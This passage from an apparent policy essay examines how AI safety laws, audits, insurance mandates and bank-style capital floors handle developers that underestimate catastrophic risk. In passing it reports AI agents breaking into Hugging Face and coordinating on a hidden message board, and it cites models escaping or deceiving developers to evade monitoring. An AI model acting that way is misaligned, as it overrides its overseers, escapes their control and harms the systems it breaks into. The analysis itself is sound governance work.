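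| Rule | Applies from | Who sets the danger threshold | Who measures the risk | Who chooses the precautions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Developer | Developer | Developer | New state office, Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2028 | Developer | Developer | Developer | Yearly outside auditor, Attorney General |
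| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State criteria due by January 2028 | Developer | Outside verifier, if the developer hires one | Developer | State vets the verifiers |
| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Developer, within the code's limits | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Developer, unless the Commission orders more | AI Office |

The table leaves out the White House accord of 29 September 2026 because it creates no legal duties, though breaking it might embarrass a developer. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as an agreement to "self-police".

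Federal law could still change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That could threaten Illinois's audit requirement. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws survive, but the full revised text was not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the debate was continuing in December, with no comprehensive federal law in place.

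### What binds a developer that thinks its model is safe?

Suppose two developers face the $10 billion accident in the running example, and each has a framework that promises round-the-clock monitoring if it estimates the yearly risk to be at least 0.75%, the level at which monitoring just pays for itself. The true risk is 1% for both. The calibrated developer estimates 1% and has to buy monitoring. The developer with t = 0.5 estimates 0.5%, so it can comply fully with the law without buying monitoring.

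A framework of this kind makes the developer buy monitoring only when t is at least 0.75, and at that level it would also buy monitoring under strict liability. The framework therefore requires a calibrated developer to monitor, but an overconfident one only has to publish a document and a summary of its favourable results.

Real frameworks may do somewhat better, because their thresholds usually concern what a model can do rather than how likely an accident is. A developer may find it easier to convince itself that an accident is unlikely than to ignore a test in which its model designed a working cyberattack. A written threshold also commits the company before it knows the test results. If its managers later want to release a model that crosses the threshold, they must take the promised precautions or change the framework.

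A developer in any of the three states can change its safety framework without an official's permission, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Publication helps outsiders notice when a company lowers its standards, but does little about standards that were too low from the start.

Some provisions apply whatever the developer believes about the risk. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, though deciding what counts as one takes some judgement. A model's escape counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but OpenAI's agents caused no known injuries when they broke into Hugging Face. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased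 catastrophic risk". An overconfident developer may sincerely conclude that an incident does not show such an increase.

The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This is one of the few rules that let an official challenge the developer's estimate itself, but it is hard to prove that a phrase like "very low" was false.

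California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger, and California lets those employees sue a developer that violates the protections. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, and its reports must reach officers and directors at least every quarter. The New York law has no equivalent protections or channel. A channel won't change a manager's mind by itself, but it makes it harder for engineers' worries to stop before they reach the top of the company, as they apparently did at OpenAI and NASA. Quarterly reports might have been too slow for OpenAI, where the July attack came only about six weeks after a team discovered the agents' message board.

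The EU has the strongest power over a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe. The Act itself imposes the duty to mitigate systemic risk, so the developer cannot escape it by writing a lenient framework. The Commission can evaluate a model, order further precautions if it has serious and well-founded concerns, and restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. In practice, the use of these powers depends on whether the Commission's staff learn enough to disagree with a company that knows far more about its own model.

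#### Are the penalties large enough?

A company may break even a legally binding promise if doing so saves it money. Suppose a developer promises monitoring in its framework, then drops the monitoring to save $60 million a year. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can each charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If all three states penalized the same lapse, the developer would pay at most $3 million the first time and $7 million for each later lapse, unless a court counted a lapse as several violations.

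The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, so a 10% chance of paying it would offset the $60 million saving.

The state laws may have more effect through the courts. None of them lets accident victims sue a developer for violating its framework, but all of them preserve other legal duties and remedies, so a victim could still use the violation as evidence of negligence. Following a lenient framework would not necessarily protect a developer either. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not providing a working radio receiver, even though other owners commonly went without one.

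Another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have removed much of this pressure. As introduced in February, it would have freed a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer published its own safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A sincerely overconfident developer would usually have met both conditions and so avoided this liability, leaving it with only its own protocol to follow.

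### Can outside auditors correct the estimate?

Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as a move from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that it works as intended. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses the developer's "internal controls" in detail. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law doesn't define that term.

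An audit like this could catch a developer that overestimates its safeguards. Anthropic relied for eleven months on classifiers that did not cover some of its traffic, and an outsider checking whether the controls matched the company's description might have noticed the gap sooner. But the auditor checks compliance, including with the developer's own framework. In the monitoring example, the auditor would confirm that the developer estimated the risk at 0.5% and that its framework therefore required nothing.

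Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima accident, formal compliance procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They want companies to document how they actually deal with emerging risks, which is harder to reduce to a checklist but also harder to audit.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois bars either from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests how much this can matter. Factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal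 limit when the true level was usually higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

Auditing an AI developer is harder than measuring smoke, because there is often no correct measurement to check the auditor's findings against. But a state could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law.

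California has instead tried to improve the supply of auditors. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI risks. The state enacted a companion bill on the same day as SB 813, 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). According to CIO Dive, the companion bill creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

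These organizations could provide the independent estimate that the Illinois audit lacks, because they are selected under the law for their ability to assess the risk itself. But no developer has to hire one. The office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. If a developer is sued after passing an audit that follows the state's standards, the court can consider the audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

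In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a stronger incentive to sign up. Competing private bodies, licensed by the government, would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. Ball thinks such bodies could adapt faster than a government regulator, which is a serious advantage in a field that changes every few months.

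Release from liability appeals least to the developers that most need an outside opinion, because they underestimate the damages they would otherwise owe. Suppose the accident in the running example would result from misuse, and certification requires monitoring but removes all liability for misuse. A calibrated developer pays $60 million to avoid $100 million in expected damages. A developer with t = 0.5 thinks it would avoid only $50 million, so it doesn't seek certification. The threshold is t = 0.6, the same as under a clear negligence rule. Certification might still attract developers below that threshold if customers or investors insisted on it.

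Outside checkers also depend on the companies for access. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article that the senator's office reprinted, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The analysis ran on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. OpenAI's help doesn't show that the findings were biased, but an investigator that needs a company's permission, credits and models can't easily begin work when the company sees no problem.

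### What happened when banks measured their own risk?

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators require a minimum because a bank with too little may fail when its borrowers default. Banks usually want to hold less than regulators want them to, because more capital tends to lower shareholders' returns.

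The first Basel accord, an international agreement from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of almost any loan to a company, however risky the company was. This encouraged banks to make riskier loans, which paid more interest but needed no more capital. Basel II, agreed in 2004, therefore let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's probability of default, and a formula turned that estimate into a capital requirement. The reasoning was much the same as the main argument for liability, that firms know more about their own risks than regulators do.

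In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the results in Germany. German banks moved to the new system one group of loans at a time, so a bank's own estimate determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. This let the researchers separate the effect of the rule from differences between banks.

In the 2016 working paper, the default rates that banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. If 2% of a bank's borrowers defaulted, an error of that size would put the bank's estimate at 1% to 1.5%, which is a belief factor of 0.5 to 0.75. Loans made under the model-based system also defaulted more often, although the banks' models had assigned them lower capital requirements.

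The banks also charged higher interest on these loans. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk and priced it in, so their low risk estimates look more like strategic understatement than sincere overconfidence. The rule also shifted lending towards large banks that adopted the models, which saved them capital, and away from smaller banks that didn't. Strict liability has a similar selection effect, but this rule favoured firms that reported low risks, whatever they believed.

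*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Matthew Plosser and João Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern in the United States. It examined large loans that several banks had made jointly to the same borrower. Each bank separately estimated that borrower's probability of default, so differences between borrowers could not explain why the estimates differed.

Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain, reported lower risks. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as one bank always using a more optimistic model. Across a whole loan portfolio, the gap in estimated default probabilities could reach one percentage point, enough to raise a typical capital ratio by up to a third, for example from 9% to 12%. Poorly capitalized banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, which suggests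 that these banks didn't fully rely on the estimates when setting prices.

In a 2013 review, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international banking rules, attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in the riskiness of their assets. But when 32 banks assessed the same hypothetical loans, their risk estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by about two percentage points up or down from a 10% benchmark.

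### Limiting what a low estimate can save

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee still let banks use their own risk models but added two limits. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of how risky they are. A bank's main capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets. Under the output floor, agreed in December 2017, a bank that uses its own models must count this total as at least 72.5% of what the regulators' standard method would give. The EU began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030.

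A simplified example is a bank with €100 billion of loans to companies. Under the standard method, it has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and needs capital of 8% of that, or €8 billion.

| Risk-weighted assets by the bank's own model | Capital needed with no limits | With the leverage ratio | With the leverage ratio and output floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| €90bn | €7.2bn | €7.2bn | €7.2bn |
| €60bn | €4.8bn | €4.8bn | €5.8bn |
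| €30bn | €2.4bn | €3.0bn | €5.8bn |

The bank can save at most €2.2 billion by using its own model, however low its risk estimate. The floor works equally well whether the bank is mistaken or lying, because the regulator doesn't need to find out which. The bank can still benefit from showing that its loans are somewhat safer than average.

A fixed limit may also make banks more honest. In *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction* (2008), Jürg Blum modelled a supervisor that can't always detect or punish a bank for understating its risk. A leverage ratio reduces what the bank gains from lying and leaves it with more money to lose if the supervisor catches it. This part of the argument doesn't apply to an overconfident bank that believes its own risk estimate.

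Some evidence suggests that the simpler measure would have been a better warning before the crisis. In *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England compared about 100 large banks. A plain leverage ratio from the end of 2006 was better than the risk-weighted ratio at distinguishing the banks that later failed from those that survived. But most of these banks did not face a binding leverage requirement at the time, and banks have more reason to manipulate a simple measure once regulators rely on it.

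#### What do the limits cost?

A bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold more capital than those loans require. Even if the bank correctly calculates its risk-weighted assets as €50 billion, the floor still treats them as €72.5 billion. When the bank's estimate is below the floor, the capital requirement gives it no reason to improve its model, although it still needs good estimates to set interest rates and avoid bad borrowers.

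Banks may also respond by taking more risk. When the leverage ratio is the limit that matters, a risky loan needs no more capital than a safe one, which brings back the problem with the 1988 rules. Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang found in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability* (2017) that EU banks close to the limit took somewhat more risk, but the extra capital more than offset it, and the banks became less likely to get into serious trouble.

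The standard method can also be wrong, and its errors affect every bank at once. EU rules let banks hold no capital against the credit risk of Greek government bonds in euros, and Greece defaulted on its bonds in 2012. A bank with an accurate model might have seen the danger, but a floor based on the standard method would not have made a bank that missed it hold more capital.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

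An AI developer under SB 53 is in roughly the same position as a bank before the floor. The law relies on the developer's estimate because the developer knows the most about its model, but a lower estimate also saves the developer money. A bank's bias is far easier to detect, though. Suppose a bank with 10,000 loans predicts that 1.25% will default in a year, and the true rate is 2%. It expects 125 defaults and gets about 200, which is very unlikely to be chance unless a recession or some other shock hit many borrowers at once. For an AI accident with a yearly risk of around 1%, the same kind of check would take roughly a thousand developer-years of data.

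The closest parallel is therefore operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, computer failures, lawsuits and similar events. Basel II let some banks use their own models to estimate a loss so large that it should happen only once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee abolished this option in its 2017 reforms because the models were too complex and their results too hard to compare. It replaced them with a formula based on a bank's size and, in most cases, its past losses. So where extreme losses were rare and the models hard to check, regulators stopped using the banks' estimates instead of just putting a floor under them.

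AI laws already use thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, which, much like a leverage ratio, are simple numbers that don't depend on how dangerous a developer thinks its model is. These thresholds now mainly determine who has to write a framework. Legislators could also require developers above them to take minimum precautions, and let a developer's own assessment add precautions but not remove any.

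The hard part is choosing the minimum, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of loan losses on which bank regulators could base their standard method. If the true yearly risk in the running example were 0.1% instead of 1%, monitoring would cost $60 million and prevent only $8 million of expected harm.

But a regulator doesn't need a precise risk estimate for every precaution. A $5 million safeguard that prevented four-fifths of the same accidents would be worth buying at any yearly risk above about 0.06%. A regulator that knew only that the risk was between 0.1% and 1% could confidently require that safeguard, but not the $60 million system. This suggests starting with cheap precautions that are worth buying across the whole plausible range, and waiting for more evidence before deciding on expensive ones.

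A minimum might also lead developers to test less, because a developer that had to buy monitoring whatever its tests found couldn't save money by proving its model safe. But it also couldn't save money by convincing itself that the risk was low or by avoiding a test that might go badly. Banking regulators compromised by letting banks use their own models to lower their capital requirements by up to 27.5%. An AI regulator could similarly relax some requirements when an independent evaluator confirmed the developer's results.

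### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows that delegation can go wrong even when a regulator sets strict safety standards and must approve each design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to act for it in checking that parts of a new aircraft meet its standards. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

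Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize such a malfunction and react within about four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House transportation committee's Democratic staff, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to react and called the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency. The FAA had formal power to reject the design, but it relied on a risk assessment based on Boeing's assumption.

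When Congress responded in December 2020, it kept delegation because the FAA lacks the staff to check everything itself. For the most critical systems, the agency must now review and validate the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates the safety findings. A similar rule for AI could leave the testing to developers but have an official examine the assumptions that most affect their risk estimates, such as the assumption that a sandbox will contain the model.

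## Can an insurer's estimate replace the developer's?

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents sets the premium by its own estimate of the risk. If the law requires developers to buy insurance, and insurers charge less when developers take precautions, even a developer that sees no danger has a reason to take them. But insurers can misjudge the risk too, and in late 2025 they offered hardly any cover for the largest AI accidents.

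### How a premium works on an overconfident developer

In the running example, an insurer that charges exactly the expected loss sets the premium at $100 million a year without monitoring and $20 million with it. Monitoring costs $60 million and cuts the premium by $80 million, so installing it saves the developer $20 million a year, whatever the value of t. Trout (2024) describes this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* as turning very uncertain costs after an accident into very certain ones before it.

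The premium also corrects the decision to release. An insured developer that uses monitoring pays $80 million a year in total, which is the full cost to society, so it releases the model only if the model is worth more than that.

All this depends on whether the insurer can tell if the developer has monitoring. Suppose it can't, and charges $100 million either way. Monitoring then saves the developer nothing in premiums, or in damages, since the policy pays for any accident. Even a calibrated developer that would have bought monitoring under strict liability now has no financial reason to, and goes without it. Economists call this reduction in care "moral hazard", and it can make badly priced insurance worse than no insurance.

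The insurer also has to get the risk roughly right. If it thinks accidents are half as likely as they are, monitoring cuts the premium by only $40 million, so no developer buys it. Compulsory insurance replaces the developer's belief factor with the insurer's, which in this example must be at least 0.75 for monitoring to be worth buying.

Finally, the policy has to cover most of the loss. A $2 billion policy pays for a fifth of the $10 billion accident, so monitoring cuts the premium by $16 million. If the developer can pay the other $8 billion itself, it expects monitoring to save it a further t × $64 million. It buys monitoring if t is at least 0.69, which is hardly an improvement on the 0.75 needed under strict liability alone. More overconfident developers need much larger policies:

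| Belief factor (t) | Smallest policy that makes monitoring worth buying |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | $1.7bn |
| 0.5 | $5bn |
| 0.2 | $6.9bn |
| 0 | $7.5bn |

Insurers often limit moral hazard with a deductible, which leaves the customer to pay the first part of any loss. A deductible does little to make an overconfident developer more careful, because the developer discounts it by t like any other damages. Refusing to cover a developer unless it accepts monitoring works better, at least if the developer can't legally operate uninsured. Some cyber insurers already refuse customers that don't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

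### Why the law has to require it

A developer with t = 0.5 and no monitoring expects to pay $50 million a year in damages, so a $100 million premium looks like a bad deal. It will turn the policy down if it can, and so will a judgment-proof developer.

Trout cites research showing that people buy too little insurance against rare disasters, and that managers have similar biases. In some markets, anxious customers buy insurance and overconfident ones don't, though he isn't sure this applies to companies. If it does, a voluntary market would mainly insure the developers whose estimates least need correcting.

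Requiring insurance can also backfire if the insurer doesn't price each developer separately. Suppose it charges two developers $60 million each, though only one has monitoring. The developer with monitoring pays $40 million more than its expected loss, and the other pays $40 million less than its own.

Some evidence suggests that insurance can make customers safer. In one American study, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, although they were already safer than average. Trout also cites Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), on bankruptcy and environmental risk, as evidence that requiring insurance can improve outcomes. But that research is about firms that couldn't pay for the damage they caused, and a mandate might help less when a rich firm misjudges its risk.

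### What insurers cover

When Trout described the market in late 2025, AI developers relied mostly on ordinary business policies. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance might pay if a carelessly built AI agent put a bug in a customer's code. General liability insurance might pay if AI in a physical product injured someone. Some cyber policies might pay if an agent created a security weakness, though that was unusual.

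Few of these policies mentioned AI. Brokers generally expected them to cover the kinds of AI accident seen so far, such as made-up answers and copyright violations, but an insurer could dispute a claim. As losses grew, more insurers were adding AI exclusions to their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

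Catastrophes were largely uninsured. Existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payout on any one claim. A developer could probably insure against its chatbot giving bad advice, but not against the $10 billion accident. Italy's 2026 decree lets victims claim directly from the liability insurer, but this helps little if the policy excludes the harm.

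### A narrow mandate

In a December 2025 paper, Trout proposed a law requiring a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes. His employer insures AI risks and could gain from such a law, though it did not fund the paper.

His earlier papers treated developers' inability to pay as the main reason for compulsory insurance. He now thinks, to his own surprise, that other problems matter more, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. Commercial insurers could cover a liability of perhaps $20 billion at most, and Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that without insurance. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. That is only an intuition, but it fits a developer that is solvent and overconfident.

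He contrasts his proposal with a broader mandate that he thinks would achieve little:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to insure | Many developers and businesses that deploy AI | A few frontier developers |
| Against what | Mostly everyday accidents | Specified catastrophes |
| Size of policy | About $100m | About $2bn or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for weapons of mass destruction or infrastructure failure |
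| Insuring through the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

The last row matters most for overconfidence. Large companies often own a "captive", an insurance company that covers only its parent. If a captive satisfied the law, the developer would in effect pay a premium based on its own estimate.

A $2 billion policy is too small to correct much overconfidence through its price alone, as the earlier arithmetic shows. Most of the correction would have to come from precautions that the insurer makes a condition of cover.

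Insurers may also refuse to sell such a policy. Trout concluded from conversations with them that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. If the risk is 1% a year, the expected annual loss on a $300 million policy is $3 million, but the premium at those rates would be $18 million to $30 million. A developer would certainly notice a premium that large, but it would overcharge a calibrated developer, as large damages multipliers do, and it would encourage monitoring only if the insurer charged less to developers that monitored.

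Trout would therefore have governments push the industry to form a new insurer, preferably a mutual, which is an insurance company that its customers own. Developers would share the savings from fewer accidents, pay for safety research together and lend the mutual their engineers. If developers couldn't agree to form a mutual, governments would force insurance companies to cover them through a joint underwriting association, which pools insurers' money for risks that none wants to take alone.

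Even critics of regulation by insurance accept that mutuals have a good record of preventing losses. But a mutual is owned by the developers whose estimates need correcting, which weakens it as a source of outside estimates. If they all underrate the risk, they may sincerely vote for premiums that are too low. Trout would require the insurer to have a high financial strength rating, which should make underpricing harder, but only if the rating agency understands AI well enough to notice it. An underwriting association would be more independent of developers but would probably know less about their models.

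### Do insurers know enough?

Insurers normally base prices on past claims, and nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Trout replies that a regulator has the same problem, and that insurers at least have a financial reason to think about rare disasters. They have also built models for hurricanes, nuclear accidents and other events with little claims data.

His own case studies suggest that insurers do this reasonably well for dangers they have already recognised but badly for others. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The insurers had in effect treated t as zero. Governments and financial markets had also missed the danger, so an outside estimate may not correct a mistake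 that everyone shares.

The AI break-ins of 2026 have since made one danger much easier to recognise, but insurers can learn little from them about how often such an incident would cost $10 billion.

#### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a close comparison because it also deals with fast-changing software and intelligent attackers. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use its history in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) to argue that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI company. Trout disagrees with some of their conclusions but accepts that this is a serious difficulty. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff expect premiums to depend on easily checked facts, such as a company's size and the industries that use its products.

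Trout thinks that even a crude premium would help by discouraging excessive releases. In the running example, a developer with t = 0.5 and no monitoring releases any model worth more than $50 million, although the true cost is $100 million. A flat premium of $100 million would stop it from releasing a model worth $70 million. But the premium gives nobody a reason to monitor, and it also keeps a model worth $90 million off the market, even though that model would have been worth releasing with monitoring.

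Cyber insurers have mostly made money. In 2017, the year the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, they paid out only 32.4% of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes mainly to the pandemic, and then fell back. But market-wide profits don't show that insurers can tell a careful customer from a careless one. Insurers also protected those profits by excluding or capping catastrophic losses, which an AI insurance mandate would make them cover.

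Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurance can increase harm. Some cyber insurers hired lawyers for their customers, and those lawyers kept damaging information about breaches hidden. This lowers the damages an insurer has to pay without making anyone safer. An AI insurer might similarly discourage a developer from recording its test results, which would worsen the problem Ramakrishnan fears, an incentive not to investigate.

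#### When insurers compete

Competition among insurers can bring back the selection problem. Suppose five insurers estimate the harm from a dangerous model that would earn $70 million, and their errors are as large and as independent as those of the five developers in the earlier example. If the developer takes the cheapest quote, there is again a 58% chance that it can afford to release the model, compared with 16% with only one insurer.

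Experienced insurers protect themselves by charging more for uncertain risks. If each of the five added $35 million to its estimate, the chance would fall to 7%. But insurers that want customers and data in a new market also have a reason to charge less.

Competition also weakens loss prevention. According to Trout, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that if an insurer spends money making a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower premium and take the benefit. Trout therefore sees an advantage in having only one insurer for AI catastrophes.

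Trout acknowledges that a single insurer has a drawback under negligence. Courts look to industry standards, so an insurer that covers every developer could keep damages down by keeping those standards low. It would make sure that everyone met the usual standard but might resist raising it. Under strict liability, it would pay for accidents whatever the standard was, which is one reason Trout wants to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability for catastrophes.

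### The nuclear precedent

Trout takes American nuclear power as a model for AI. Electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and no insurer would offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy insurance, and the government promised to cover losses above what the policies paid. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers.

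The government's own fee for nuclear plants was a poor safety incentive. As Trout (2024) explains in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, officials multiplied each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator couldn't reduce its fee by running the plant more safely. Private insurers provide a better incentive. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect the plants and adds surcharges to premiums based on what they find. These surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports.

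None of this prevented the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The accident shows that compulsory insurance was not enough to make the industry safe. But a single accident can't show that insurance failed, because there might have been more accidents without it.

He offers one comparison in the insurers' favour. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 report for the government had put the rate at once in 20,000. A later review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Taking that figure as the true rate would give the official estimate a belief factor of roughly 0.02.

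However, the 1981 study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums may already have reflected the accident. Premiums also include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so they imply a higher risk than the insurer expects. The case is good evidence that insurers were less optimistic than the official experts, but weaker evidence that they would have been right before the accident.

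### A government scheme with independent forecasters

No insurer could pay for the worst AI catastrophes, so Trout proposed in 2024 that the government act as the insurer for these. Each developer would pay a compulsory fee for every large training run, based on the size of the run and on how dangerous a panel of forecasters thought models of that size were. Most of the panel would be independent experts, but developers would also take part because they know things that outsiders don't.

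To encourage honest answers, the government would pay forecasters by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each forecaster gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Forecasters earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. In theory, a forecaster who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too.

A developer still has a reason to understate the risk if its fee depends on the estimate. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee, which would guard equally well against deliberate understatement and sincere mistakes. The large number of independent forecasters might matter more in practice. If 19 of them put the risk in the running example at 1% and the developer put it at 0.5%, the average would be 0.975%, and including the developer's estimate would cut its fee by only $2.5 million.

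The scheme is essentially a fee that a regulator sets in advance using forecasters' estimates. The forecasters are paid to report honestly, but if the whole field is too optimistic, their honest estimates will still be too low. The fee also depends mainly on computing power, so it has some of the same weakness as the old nuclear fee. A developer that installed monitoring would pay less only if the next survey included a question about it.

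### Making rivals pay

Friedman would have a developer's competitors assess it. Under his proposal for shared residual liability, if a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers must pay the rest. Since each could lose money through a rival's carelessness, each would have a reason to check its rivals' safety and press them to improve.

Suppose the developer in the running example has $4 billion and its four rivals must pay the remaining $6 billion. Monitoring then reduces expected payments by $32 million a year for the developer and $48 million a year for the rivals together. If the developer has t = 0.5, it expects only $16 million of benefit and won't spend $60 million on monitoring. Calibrated rivals would gain by contributing the missing $44 million or by pressing the developer to pay it.

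If the rivals also underestimate the risk by half, they see a benefit of only $24 million, and nobody buys monitoring. The arrangement works only if their belief factor about this developer is at least 0.92. They would also have to agree on who pays, and each would prefer that the others did.

Rivals would probably share some of the developer's optimism, since developers' errors are not fully independent. But the business owners in the 1988 survey were more realistic about other people's businesses than about their own. A developer that thinks its own safeguards are excellent may readily believe that a competitor's are poor. Rivals could therefore usefully criticize one company's unusual confidence, but they are a weak check on assumptions that the whole industry makes.

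They also need access to each other's secrets. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers can agree on safety practices and outside audits.

Friedman would divide the bill by a formula based on measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. This keeps developers' own risk estimates out of the calculation, but a developer can't reduce its share by installing monitoring, because the formula depends more on size than on care. If rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, they have no financial stake in the safety of one that can pay the full $10 billion. Friedman considers a lower threshold, which would give rivals a stake in more accidents but leave the responsible developer with less to lose.

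The nuclear industry has tried something similar. In 1975 Congress made reactor operators cover one another's excess losses, but they would pay only after an accident. Trout observes that they formed no mutual or effective self-regulatory body until after Three Mile Island, once they had also begun paying premiums in advance. Rivals who think a catastrophe is unlikely will discount a bill that arrives only after one, just as they discount ordinary liability. Collecting part of their contributions every year would give them a cost they could not discount.
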